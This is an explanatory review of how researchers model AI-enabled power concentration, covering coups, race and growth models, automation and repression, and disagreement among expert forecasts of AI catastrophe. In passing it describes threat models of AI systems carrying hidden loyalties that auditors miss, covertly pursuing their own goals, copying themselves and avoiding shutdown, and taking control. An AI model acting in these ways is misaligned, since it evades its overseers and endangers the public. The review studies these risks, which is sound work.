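A coup is the easiest form of power concentration to model, because it has plotters, a target and a sequence of steps. For a coup that uses an AI system with a hidden loyalty, an analyst could draw a fault tree in which three events must all occur: someone inserts the loyalty, auditors miss it and the army buys the system.

Gradual routes to extreme power are much harder to break into steps. A company might buy a competitor, win a government contract and hire former officials. Each action is legal and not dangerous by itself, so an event tree has no obvious starting point. Wealth also buys political influence, which brings more wealth. An ordinary Bayesian network can't show this loop, because its arrows can't lead back to where they began. An analyst can include the loop by drawing a separate copy of the network for each year, but then has to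 estimate many more probabilities.

It is also unclear what to measure. SaferAI's cyber models estimate damage in dollars, but neither money nor deaths would capture a loss of power. An analyst would need to measure whether courts, voters or competitors could still remove those in power, and people would disagree about the threshold.

An AI company would also have a conflict of interest in modelling power concentration, because it would have to estimate what its own executives, or the government that regulates it, might do. When it models cyberattacks, it estimates what criminals might do with its product. Independent modelling is therefore more important for power concentration than for most other risks.

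### What the law requires

Companies already have legal reasons to attempt some of these calculations. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers asks signatories to model the most serious risks using "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define these methods and that experts don't agree on what they are. If one company used broad bands and another used a detailed simulation, a regulator might be unable to tell whether their results differed because of the AI systems or the methods.

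American state laws also leave much of the method open. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks, which include events that could kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act requires them to publish plans for preventing severe harm and to report serious safety incidents.

Aviation has a more exact rule. American regulators require that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Touzet and colleagues describe a similar system for AI, in which regulators set the highest acceptable risk, developers model their systems, and independent experts audit the results. They also found that industries such as aviation and nuclear power demand firm guarantees as well as probabilities for the worst accidents. Engineers can often provide these guarantees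 because they designed every part of the machine, but nobody can yet provide them for a large AI system.

Murray and colleagues list four risks from the European code: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Power concentration isn't among them, so a company might satisfy the code without estimating the chance that its own leaders will use AI to escape all outside control.

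## What do race and growth models say about who ends up with power?

A risk model can include the chance that a company will release a dangerous AI system, but someone has to estimate that chance. Game theorists try to estimate it from what the company stands to gain or lose. Economists assume a rule for how fast economies grow and calculate who ends up with most of the world's output. Both derive their answers from assumptions, so a reader can change an assumption and see which conclusions change.

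### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster for everyone.

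The maximum, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If µ is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by dropping its precautions. The model also includes enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. At the maximum enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

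Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose there are n teams and none knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety, s, by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But lower safety also adds danger in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added danger balance when s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. Two teams with µ and e both equal to 1 choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%.

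The table uses the model's formulas to give the chance of disaster when µ is 2 and enmity is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra rivals usually add danger because each team is less likely to win by being careful, so it has less to lose by taking risks. Knowing rivals' progress also adds danger, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. Extra rivals can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With the importance of skill (µ) at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

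In all three versions the most capable team wins, as it would have if every team had been careful. The teams' risk-taking cancels out, so the race makes disaster more likely without changing who gets the power.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. But their model treats any safe victory as a success for the winner and leaves out what the winner does next. A merger could reduce the risk of disaster and still leave one organisation with the exclusive access to AI that a coup plotter would want.

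### What later race models changed

In the 2013 model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows it to be worse. It models two states, each of which either races towards superintelligence or pauses to make it safe.

In a simplified example, two equally capable states compete for a prize worth 1, and the loser gets nothing. If only one races, it is sure to win. Any race carries a 15% chance of a catastrophe that lowers each state's payoff by C.

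| | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Value of pausing | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| Value of racing | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If the rival pauses, pausing is better whenever C is above about 2.3. If the rival races, the harm from a catastrophe is the same whatever the state does, so it cancels out of the comparison and racing is better, however terrible the catastrophe would be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports a similar cancellation as its core finding. When C is above about 2.3, it is therefore stable for both states to pause and also for both to race, and the outcome depends on whether they trust each other.

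The full model by Roussel and colleagues also allows for states of unequal strength and uncertainty about who would win. If the harm they fear is great enough, both states pause even if they don't trust each other. In another case, the leader pauses while the weaker state races because the weaker state sees a chance to overtake.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because fear of uncontrolled AI is growing. Their evidence is mainly open letters and opinion polls, which don't show that any government is as afraid as the model requires. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised some of those letters. The model's 15% risk figure is also based on opinion, since it comes from surveys of experts.

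Real companies can change how fast they develop AI. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can do this while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading company's AI gets ahead of safety research, both companies face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good. If their profits grow by 20% a year when both race and 10% when both keep to the pace of safety research, keeping pace is better for both if racing carries a risk of disaster of more than about 10% a year.

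Each company might still race to get ahead of the other. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they study. At intermediate levels, companies may settle into either racing or restraint, and at high levels racing is no longer an equilibrium.

In this model, restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities for a while, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This reverses the 2013 model's result about information. In that model each team chooses only once, so learning about a rival can't help a team respond to cheating. AI companies make such choices repeatedly, so the newer result applies better to them.

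*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives illustrative numbers for three companies. If they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on research, this would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%.

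The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from an example by the AI Futures Project. Gan then set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at that speed. The common rule would also be drastic, because computing power keeps doubling every six months in the model. Halving the share used for capability research, from 50% to 25%, delays the end by only four months. By Gan's formula, delaying it to 69 months requires cutting that share to about 0.06%, which is close to a ban.

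Gan finds that if one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down too, but by less. Gan also finds that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, wouldn't slow the race because it sets no limit on speed.

Experiments offer limited evidence of how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who fell behind turned to unsafe development, much like the weaker state in the model by Roussel and colleagues. But unsafe players risked only their own winnings, and the finding came from exploratory analysis. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeats a similar race with language models, which followed more extreme strategies than people did, and this is a reason not to use them as substitutes for human players.

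### When a head start grows

Race models take the value of winning as given, whereas growth models can help show how large it might be. A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a Forethought paper, gives a simple example of two economies on the same growth path, with one ahead of the other. At time t, the size of the leader's economy is e to the power (t + c)^n and the size of the follower's is e to the power t^n, where e is about 2.718, c is the leader's head start in time, and n determines whether growth speeds up.

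The leader's size divided by the other's is e^((t + c)^n − t^n). When n is 1, the exponent is just c, so the ratio never changes. When n is 2, the exponent is 2ct + c², so the ratio keeps rising. The table shows how many times larger the leader is when c is 1.

| Type of growth | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady (n = 1) | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Speeding up (n = 1.5) | 2.7 | 6.2 | 10.7 | 16.5 |
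| Speeding up faster (n = 2) | 2.7 | 20 | 148 | 1,097 |

A leader can pull further ahead of a follower without doing anything better. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, compares the effect to cyclists starting down a hill one after another, where a fixed gap in time becomes a growing gap in distance. In the central scenario of its growth model, late adoption of AI leaves average incomes in developing countries at about a fifth of what they would have been without the delay.

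However, the leader's head start in time stays the same. If the leader reaches a limit and stops growing, the follower reaches the same limit c later. To dominate permanently, the leader must therefore use its temporary advantage to stop the follower from catching up.

The result also depends on growth speeding up. In RAND's growth model for 2025 to 2045, embracing AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to growth. If only one country gained that much each year for 20 years, its economy would roughly double relative to everyone else's, which would be a huge change but far short of world domination.

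### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) uses a different equation, in which an economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size. The reasoning is that once AI and robots can do all work, a country can spend its output on building more of them. Suppose one bloc of countries has 60% of world output and starts by growing at 6% a year, while the rest of the world has 40% and starts at 4%. The larger bloc's share rises to 69% after ten years, 86% after 15 and 98% after 16 and a half. Two months later its output would be infinite, so the equation must stop being accurate before then.

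If other countries trade freely with one another, a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to pull away from them. The United States produces about a quarter, so the others would outgrow it, but the United States and its allies together already produce more than half. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%.

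No country makes everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on suppliers in many countries. Cutting off trade could temporarily reduce everyone's output to a third of its previous level. Forethought replies that a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and might accept a short loss to gain dominance.

Forethought considers the spread of technology a more serious obstacle. Followers can copy or steal what the leader had to invent, as China did when DeepSeek built on American training methods. Physical production is also a bottleneck, because most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States. American AI companies could earn a lot by telling German factories how to build better robots, but those robots would be located in Germany.

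A leader would have to block many profitable sales to prevent this. Forethought thinks that would take a large, coordinated effort, perhaps by democracies trying to outgrow authoritarian countries or by a group that had already seized power in a coup. American policy, however, partly favours exports. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) presents technology exports as a means to global dominance, although they also help other countries learn.

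One commenter in the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks and spying happen at human speed, so a country whose AI progressed much faster could stay ahead even if rivals stole its secrets. This is plausible for software, but a rival that also had good AI might be able to build a factory from stolen plans quickly.

A leading country could make its advantage permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled solar power in space could remain dominant after others had copied its technology. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could claim nearly all of that energy or only about 60%.

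Forethought considers it unlikely but plausible that a single company could outgrow the world. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, such as factories and machines. A company that started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. If it doubled its capital once a year, Forethought's estimate for the period just after human-level AI, it would have only about $1.7 trillion after the same nine months. Forethought later said faster doubling was more plausible if AI research had already sped up enormously. The company would also have to keep its monopoly on the best AI and persuade governments not to intervene.

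### Would rivals wait?

Forethought's essay deliberately leaves out military action. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a country that expects to become powerless has a reason to attack while it still can. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes using this threat as a deterrent. If one country tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage or destroy the data centres it was using.

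Suppose a leader values dominance at 100, sharing power at 40 and a failed bid at 0. It will hold back only if it thinks sabotage is more than 60% likely to succeed. If secrecy or better cyber defences cut that chance to 30%, a bid is worth 70 on average, more than the 40 from sharing power, and deterrence fails. Rivals therefore have to notice the bid early and act before the leader's defences become too strong. This gives them a reason to strike on weak evidence, which could start a war over a project that was never a bid for dominance.

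Rivals could also attack the supply of chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that a blockade or invasion of Taiwan could end the West's advantage in AI. A growth equation can't predict whether a government would take that risk, so a prediction that the leader will extend its lead holds only if rivals don't stop it.

### When rulers no longer need workers

A country can become more unequal internally even if it never outgrows its rivals. *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) models a society of workers, who live on wages, and capitalists, who own the machines. Workers can revolt, and they seize the capital if enough of them take part. Each worker has to guess what the others will do, like the soldiers in Singh's account of coups. A revolt is more likely to succeed when wages are low compared with income from capital.

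Each company automates a task whenever a machine is cheaper than a worker, and ignores its small contribution to the risk of revolt. A government acting for all capitalists would take that risk into account. If limiting automation were its only tool, it would choose the level that maximised total wages. Extra income from capital wouldn't help the capitalists, because it would increase the rewards of revolt by the same proportion.

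The government can also keep the peace by taxing capital to fund public services, or by repression. As automation spreads, wages give workers less reason to support the system, so keeping the peace through public services becomes more expensive. Repression costs a fixed share of output. The government therefore switches to repression as capital accumulates, unless the threat of revolt is weak or repression is very expensive.

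In one of the paper's examples, repression costs 65% of output and leaves a 5% chance of a successful revolt. Once nearly all income goes to capital, owners who choose repression can expect 33% of output (0.35 × 0.95). If they redistribute instead, they keep half, but the government has only a 62% chance of surviving, so they can expect 31%. If AI surveillance reduced the cost of repression from 65% to 30% of output, the owners' expected share under repression would double to 67%.

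The same calculation applies to democracy. With the costlier repression, very rich owners would support a coup if voters taxed them at more than about two thirds, and with the cheaper kind, at more than about one third. Letting companies create new kinds of work for people doesn't change the choice between redistribution and repression.

The model assumes that capitalists are united and can buy repression. In reality, owners disagree and soldiers can refuse orders. *AI-enabled coups* and *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) both warn that AI could replace soldiers. If it did, repression would become more reliable and, as in the example, cheaper.

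Owners might also have more to lose from automation than the model assumes. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (2025) argues that if AI eliminates skilled jobs, demand for mass-produced goods may collapse, hurting owners too. The historical evidence is also mixed. Acemoglu and colleagues report that Mexico repressed miners who feared losing their jobs to machines, while the American authorities responded to the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 by finding new ways to compensate workers.

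### Which conclusions survive?

In the race models, a more valuable victory makes racing more attractive. In the 2013 model, halving enmity among five teams that know one another's capabilities cuts the risk from 67% to 45%. In the simplified game between two states, giving the loser 0.3 instead of nothing lowers the value of C above which mutual restraint is stable from 2.3 to 1.3. Gan likewise finds that the contest for commercial leadership explains much of the extra danger from racing. Its share, averaged over two methods of calculation, is 65% if racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe and 44% if the chance is 25%, but the individual results range from about 19% to over 90%.

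The effect of extra rivals is less certain. In Gan's model, adding companies makes each one race harder if the total danger at a given level of research stays the same however many there are. If each company adds its own danger, they may slow down as more join, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. Gan also finds a way to reduce racing without merging companies. If every company published its discoveries immediately, they would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead.

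In growth models, a leader becomes permanently dominant only if growth keeps speeding up and the leader has more than half of world output, blocks the spread of technology, survives any attack and secures its position before others catch up. Sharing technology would make dominance less likely and give everyone less reason to race. But it would also give dangerous capabilities to more people, a risk that neither Gan's model nor Forethought's includes.

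The argument about workers holds if automation shrinks the share of income that goes to wages, the threat of revolt is serious, and owners can afford repression. It doesn't depend on a race, a dominant country or explosive growth, so it is less sensitive to the pace of AI progress than the argument about countries. However, Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still lack systematic evidence on how automation changes politics.

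## Why do reports on the same danger reach different conclusions?

In late 2025, specialists on the Delphi panel put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5% on average. In mid-2026, the median LEAP expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. The panels meant different things by "catastrophe", so these figures don't show that they disagreed.

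Estimates can also differ because they cover different periods or assume different conditions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against directly combining estimates that differ in any of these ways. A reader can see where people disagree about what AI will do only after allowing for these differences. The most direct attempt to identify those disagreements is Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the follow-up to the 2022 tournament that brought together sceptics and people concerned about AI.

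The first table compares studies of takeover or mass death.

| Study | What counts | By when | AI progress assumed | Policy assumed | Who judged | Result | Main advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, dangerous capabilities | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | 2030 | Not specified | No new safeguards, or cost-effective ones | 120 specialists | 21.5%, or 12% | Regulation and liability |
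| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2030 | Slow, or rapid | Not specified | Median expert | 0.08%, or 1% | None |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | Extinction, or a collapse lasting a million years | 2100 | Not specified | Not specified | 11 sceptics, 11 concerned | 0.12%, and 20% | Find more informative questions |
| Carlsmith | AI permanently disempowers humanity | 2070 | Estimated as one of the steps | Not specified | One author | 5%, later over 10% | None |
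| Vermeer, in Scientific American | Every human dies | No date | Enough to attempt it | Not specified | Three researchers | Very hard, not ruled out | Fewer nuclear weapons, better disease surveillance |
| Smith and colleagues | Rogue agents attack worldwide | 12–18 months ahead | Enough to carry out the attack | Much like today's | 50 participants | A list of gaps | Build analysis capacity, resilience and a response plan |
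| Government Office for Science, Take-Off | AI covertly pursues its own goals | 2030 | Better than experts at nearly all mental work | No new British policy | The office, with outside experts | A scenario, no probability | Test policies against it |
| AI Futures Project, race ending | AI takes control and kills almost everyone | 2030 | Superintelligence by the end of 2027 | Officials let the company continue | The authors | A story, no probability | Later, an agreement to slow down |

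The second covers power concentration.

| Study | What counts | By when | AI progress assumed | Policy assumed | Who judged | Result | Main advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, power centralization | Catastrophic harm from concentrated power or unfairly shared benefits | 2030 | Not specified | No new safeguards, or cost-effective ones | 80 specialists | 18%, or 11% | Competition policy, labour protections |
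| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP | At least two of eight large democracies turn authoritarian | 2040 | Rapid | Not specified | Median expert | About 25% | None |
| *AI-enabled coups* | A small group uses AI to seize a state | No date | Better than top experts | Weak safeguards | Three authors | "Alarmingly high", no figure | Rules for AI companies and armies |
| Government Office for Science, Transformation Economy | Two companies dominate AI | 2030 | Matches most people at most mental work | No new British policy | The office, with outside experts | A scenario, no probability | Test policies against it |
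| AI Futures Project, slowdown ending | A small committee controls superhuman AI | 2028 | Superhuman, after a short delay | Government merges AI projects | The authors | A story, no probability | Later, several developers in several countries |

Race and growth models don't appear because their results hold only for whatever values the modeller chooses.

### How much of the gap is definition?

A catastrophe as LEAP defines it would kill more than 800 million people, so it would also meet the Delphi panel's threshold. But the Delphi panel could also count purely financial losses, which LEAP's definition excludes. LEAP's figure should therefore be lower, and one person could consistently answer 21.5% to the Delphi panel's question and 1% to LEAP's. Saeri and colleagues make a similar point about earlier forecasting tournaments, whose estimates for 2030 ran from 0.01% to 0.35%.

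Different definitions may not explain the whole gap, however. LEAP also asked experts about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a 25% chance that it happens by 2031, which together imply about 15.5% by 2031. The threshold for this event is lower in most respects than the one for the Delphi catastrophe, yet 15.5% is below the Delphi figure for a single one of its 24 risks.

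The gap between the LEAP and Delphi figures has several possible causes. LEAP asked about a single event, whereas a Delphi expert could add up five years of losses. The Delphi experts also had to assume no new safeguards, and they rated only risks in their own field. Finally, the Delphi figure is an average and LEAP's is a median, which can make a large difference. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics' 11 final answers had a median of 0.12% but an average of 0.46%. Once these differences are taken into account, the two panels may still disagree, but by far less than the headline figures suggest.

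Both panels would class a disease that killed 99.99% of people as a catastrophe, but RAND would not class it as extinction. It would meet the threshold used by Rosenberg and colleagues only if the population stayed below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years.

Carlsmith's definition covers a permanent takeover that leaves everyone alive, but the LEAP and RAND definitions don't. One concerned participant in the 2023 discussions lowered their forecast of existential catastrophe partly by moving some of the probability to AI takeover. Someone who saw only the lower number might wrongly conclude that the participant had become less worried.

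Public statements are even harder to compare. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of "doom" by well-known researchers, from Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% to Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9%, but notes that many give no date. By "doom", some people mean extinction and others mean permanent disempowerment. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) likewise found that insiders who quote such odds don't share a definition.

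### Why 18% and 25% measure different things

The two figures for power concentration look closer than those for deaths, but they are harder to compare because neither outcome includes the other. With deaths, one outcome does include the other, so a reader knows which probability should be higher.

If two large democracies turned authoritarian, that would meet LEAP's condition, but it would normally count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study only if the new regimes became locked in. A Delphi expert could call it a catastrophe if a few AI companies took most of the gains from automation while every democracy survived, but that outcome would not count towards LEAP's condition.

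The periods differ too. A 25% chance by 2040 amounts to only about 10% in any five years if the risk is spread evenly. But it probably wouldn't be, since LEAP's question assumes rapid AI progress by 2030 and most of the political effects might come afterwards.

Anyone wanting the probability of an AI-enabled coup would have to ask for it directly and specify whether an elected leader who gradually disables the courts counts as a plotter.

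### Different assumptions about speed and policy

Saeri and colleagues told their experts what to assume about policy but left them to guess how fast AI would progress. The Forecasting Research Institute told its panel what speed of progress to assume and left it to guess what policies would be in place.

LEAP's low figures for mass death may partly reflect some panellists' confidence that governments would respond to early disasters. The Delphi panel's business-as-usual figures are for a scenario with no such response. Asking both panels about the same four cases (slow and rapid progress, each with and without new safeguards) would show how much of the gap between their figures this difference in assumptions explains.

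### The sceptics and the concerned

Rosenberg and colleagues could study disagreement more directly because all their participants answered the same question. From April to May 2023, they ran an **adversarial collaboration**, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had each put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the earlier tournament. The team also chose 11 concerned participants whom it expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%.

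Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on an online forum and in one-to-one video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. They also looked for **cruxes**, questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their estimates of the risk by 2100. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 ideas. The team turned 33 of them into questions for quick forecasts and selected four for about an hour's work each.

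| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even the small changes in forecasts had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another had learnt more about how many species survived the arrival of humans.

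The most useful question for narrowing the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

An example from the study shows why one answer changes so little. A sceptic starts with a risk estimate of 1% and thinks there is a 20% chance that some warning sign will appear. If the sign appears, he will raise his estimate to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, he will lower it to 0.41%. The warning would more than triple his estimate but still leave it far below 20%.

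Evidence may still be useful. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* points out that people who disagree a lot probably won't find one question that settles much of their disagreement, because if they could, they would already disagree less. The 5% figure also applies to only one question at a time. Several warnings together might change people's views more, but the researchers didn't know how the questions were related, so they couldn't estimate the combined effect.

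Adversarial collaborations in other fields haven't reliably produced agreement either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars surveyed reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars had usually run a study together, which isn't possible for questions about the year 2100.

The 20-point gap also isn't a measure of how divided experts are in general, since the organisers recruited people because they disagreed.

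### What they still disagreed about

Both groups thought it very likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. The median sceptic put the probability at 90% and the median concerned participant at 88%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Some sceptics expected many tasks to keep needing people, and thought AI would need physical as well as mental abilities to do severe damage.

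This difference in speed largely disappears over a long enough period. Asked about the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI and the sceptics gave 30%. But the question also covered more outcomes, including a halving of the population and very low human wellbeing, so we can't tell how much of the agreement came from the longer period.

The groups also disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, and they wanted different evidence about it. The questions that would most change the concerned group's minds were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics wanted to see harmful power-seeking or the development of lethal technologies. A breakthrough in alignment might therefore reassure the concerned group without affecting the sceptics much. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 are closer to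 the demonstrations the sceptics asked for, so it would be worth asking the same 22 people the original question again.

A third dispute was over how well society would respond. This was the only dispute on which opinions visibly changed during the project, and they changed because of outside events. People who expect governments to react to warnings can accept much of the technical argument for AI risk and still think catastrophe is unlikely.

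Finally, the sceptics thought that killing everyone would remain difficult. When the outcome was changed from existential catastrophe to the death of more than 60% of humanity, the sceptics' median rose to 1% and the concerned group's to 32%. The concerned group's median was then 32 times the sceptics', down from about 170 times, though the gap in percentage points grew. So the sceptics' estimate was low partly because they thought it would be hard to kill everyone, but most of the disagreement remains when the outcome allows for survivors.

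RAND and the Existential Risk Observatory also disagree partly about what to study, because they differ on whether takeover without extinction counts. The rest of their dispute is about a factual question, whether an AI could spread a disease without capable robots. RAND's full report treats such robots as necessary, while *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that an AI could hire or persuade people to do the work.

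These disputes came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived, and they put more trust in arguments with several steps. In the online discussion of the results, one reader suggested that this difference in trust might not come from temperament, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to make a longer argument. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them.

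That reply assumes that the concerned view depends on a long chain of events. According to a third reader, the concerned group's summary began by saying that *avoiding* extinction requires many things to go right, and the sceptics left this out when they summarised the concerned view. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups generally understood each other well, but if the third reader is right, this omission would be important. Carlsmith and Soares had the same dispute about whether catastrophe needs many conditions or just one.

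Most of these disagreements are about facts and causes. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyses debates between prominent figures, also finds that disputes over existential risk are mainly about what AI will do rather than which outcomes are desirable. Different probabilities do not always imply different policies. One sceptic thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance.

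### How the method shapes the advice

Michael Vermeer worked on both RAND's extinction study and its Robot Insurgency exercise, which produced quite different advice. The extinction study examined what an AI could use to kill everyone, so Vermeer's article in Scientific American mostly recommends guarding against those dangers, though it also favours investing in AI safety research. The exercise's scenario began after rogue agents had attacked, so participants mostly asked for better ways to respond.

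The exercise began after the agents had escaped, so participants could hardly have chosen to prevent the escape. A government that relied only on exercises would learn a lot about emergency planning but might learn little about which systems companies shouldn't build.

Threat models focus on particular people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar asked how a president, a chief executive or a general could seize power, so they recommended limits on what each of these leaders can order an AI to do. Race models treat competitors as broadly similar and vary their incentives, which leads to proposals such as a common limit on research. Even if the researchers agreed on the facts, neither approach would be likely to lead to the other's recommendations.

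Scenario sets lead to stress tests rather than recommendations. The Government Office for Science says its scenarios are not a statement of policy, but readers can still find policies in them. Digital Policy Alert's *Government Office for Science published AI 2030 Scenarios report* presents the office's earlier set as a reason to consider rules on how dominant companies behave, because it includes the possibility that a few firms will control the most advanced AI.

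Saeri and colleagues asked experts in the Delphi study who was responsible for each risk, so they recommend ways to hold developers to account, including liability and mandatory insurance. They acknowledge that they didn't ask which measures would work or what they would cost. The 21.5% may be a reason to do something, but the case for liability and insurance in particular depends on economic reasoning and on experience in other industries.

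### Funders, authors and readers

Some reports disclose who could have influenced them. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the Delphi study and reviewed its design but, according to Saeri and colleagues, did not influence the data or their interpretation. The core team declared no competing interests. Many panellists are also named as authors, and some may work for organisations with a stake in AI policy, but the team says that nobody with a competing interest helped to design or analyse the study.

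Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, funded the adversarial collaboration. Its staff recommended some of the concerned participants and some of the sceptics' reading, and took part in a question-and-answer session for the sceptics. The choice of participants could have affected the concerned group's 20% estimate, even if nobody intended it to. The reading had little visible effect, since the sceptics' median estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points.

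The same foundation is connected to several other projects. Carlsmith worked there when he wrote his report, and Davidson worked there earlier in his career. Davidson has also worked at Britain's AI Security Institute. RAND lists Coefficient Giving among the philanthropic supporters of its Global and Emerging Risks division, along with Jaan Tallinn, Longview and The Pew Charitable Trusts, but the list doesn't show who paid for any particular report. The foundation has connections to work with very different conclusions, including the sceptics' 0.12%, so a reader couldn't predict a report's conclusion from its funder.

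Some people also contribute to more than one project. Rose Hadshar co-wrote both *AI-enabled coups* and the adversarial collaboration, and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project commented on a draft of the collaboration. Shared authors may explain why even reports with different funders use similar concepts, such as hidden goals or loyalties.

A report's audience can determine its scope. RAND (2024), sponsored by the US Department of Homeland Security, assesses global catastrophic risks to inform the Federal Emergency Management Agency. It covers AI alongside asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, which suits an agency that has to prepare for all of them but leaves less room for a danger like a coup. Deadlines can also limit what a report considers. The Government Office for Science says in its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* that experts developed and reviewed the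 first set of scenarios quickly for the 2023 summit, so the set may have missed some evidence or perspectives.
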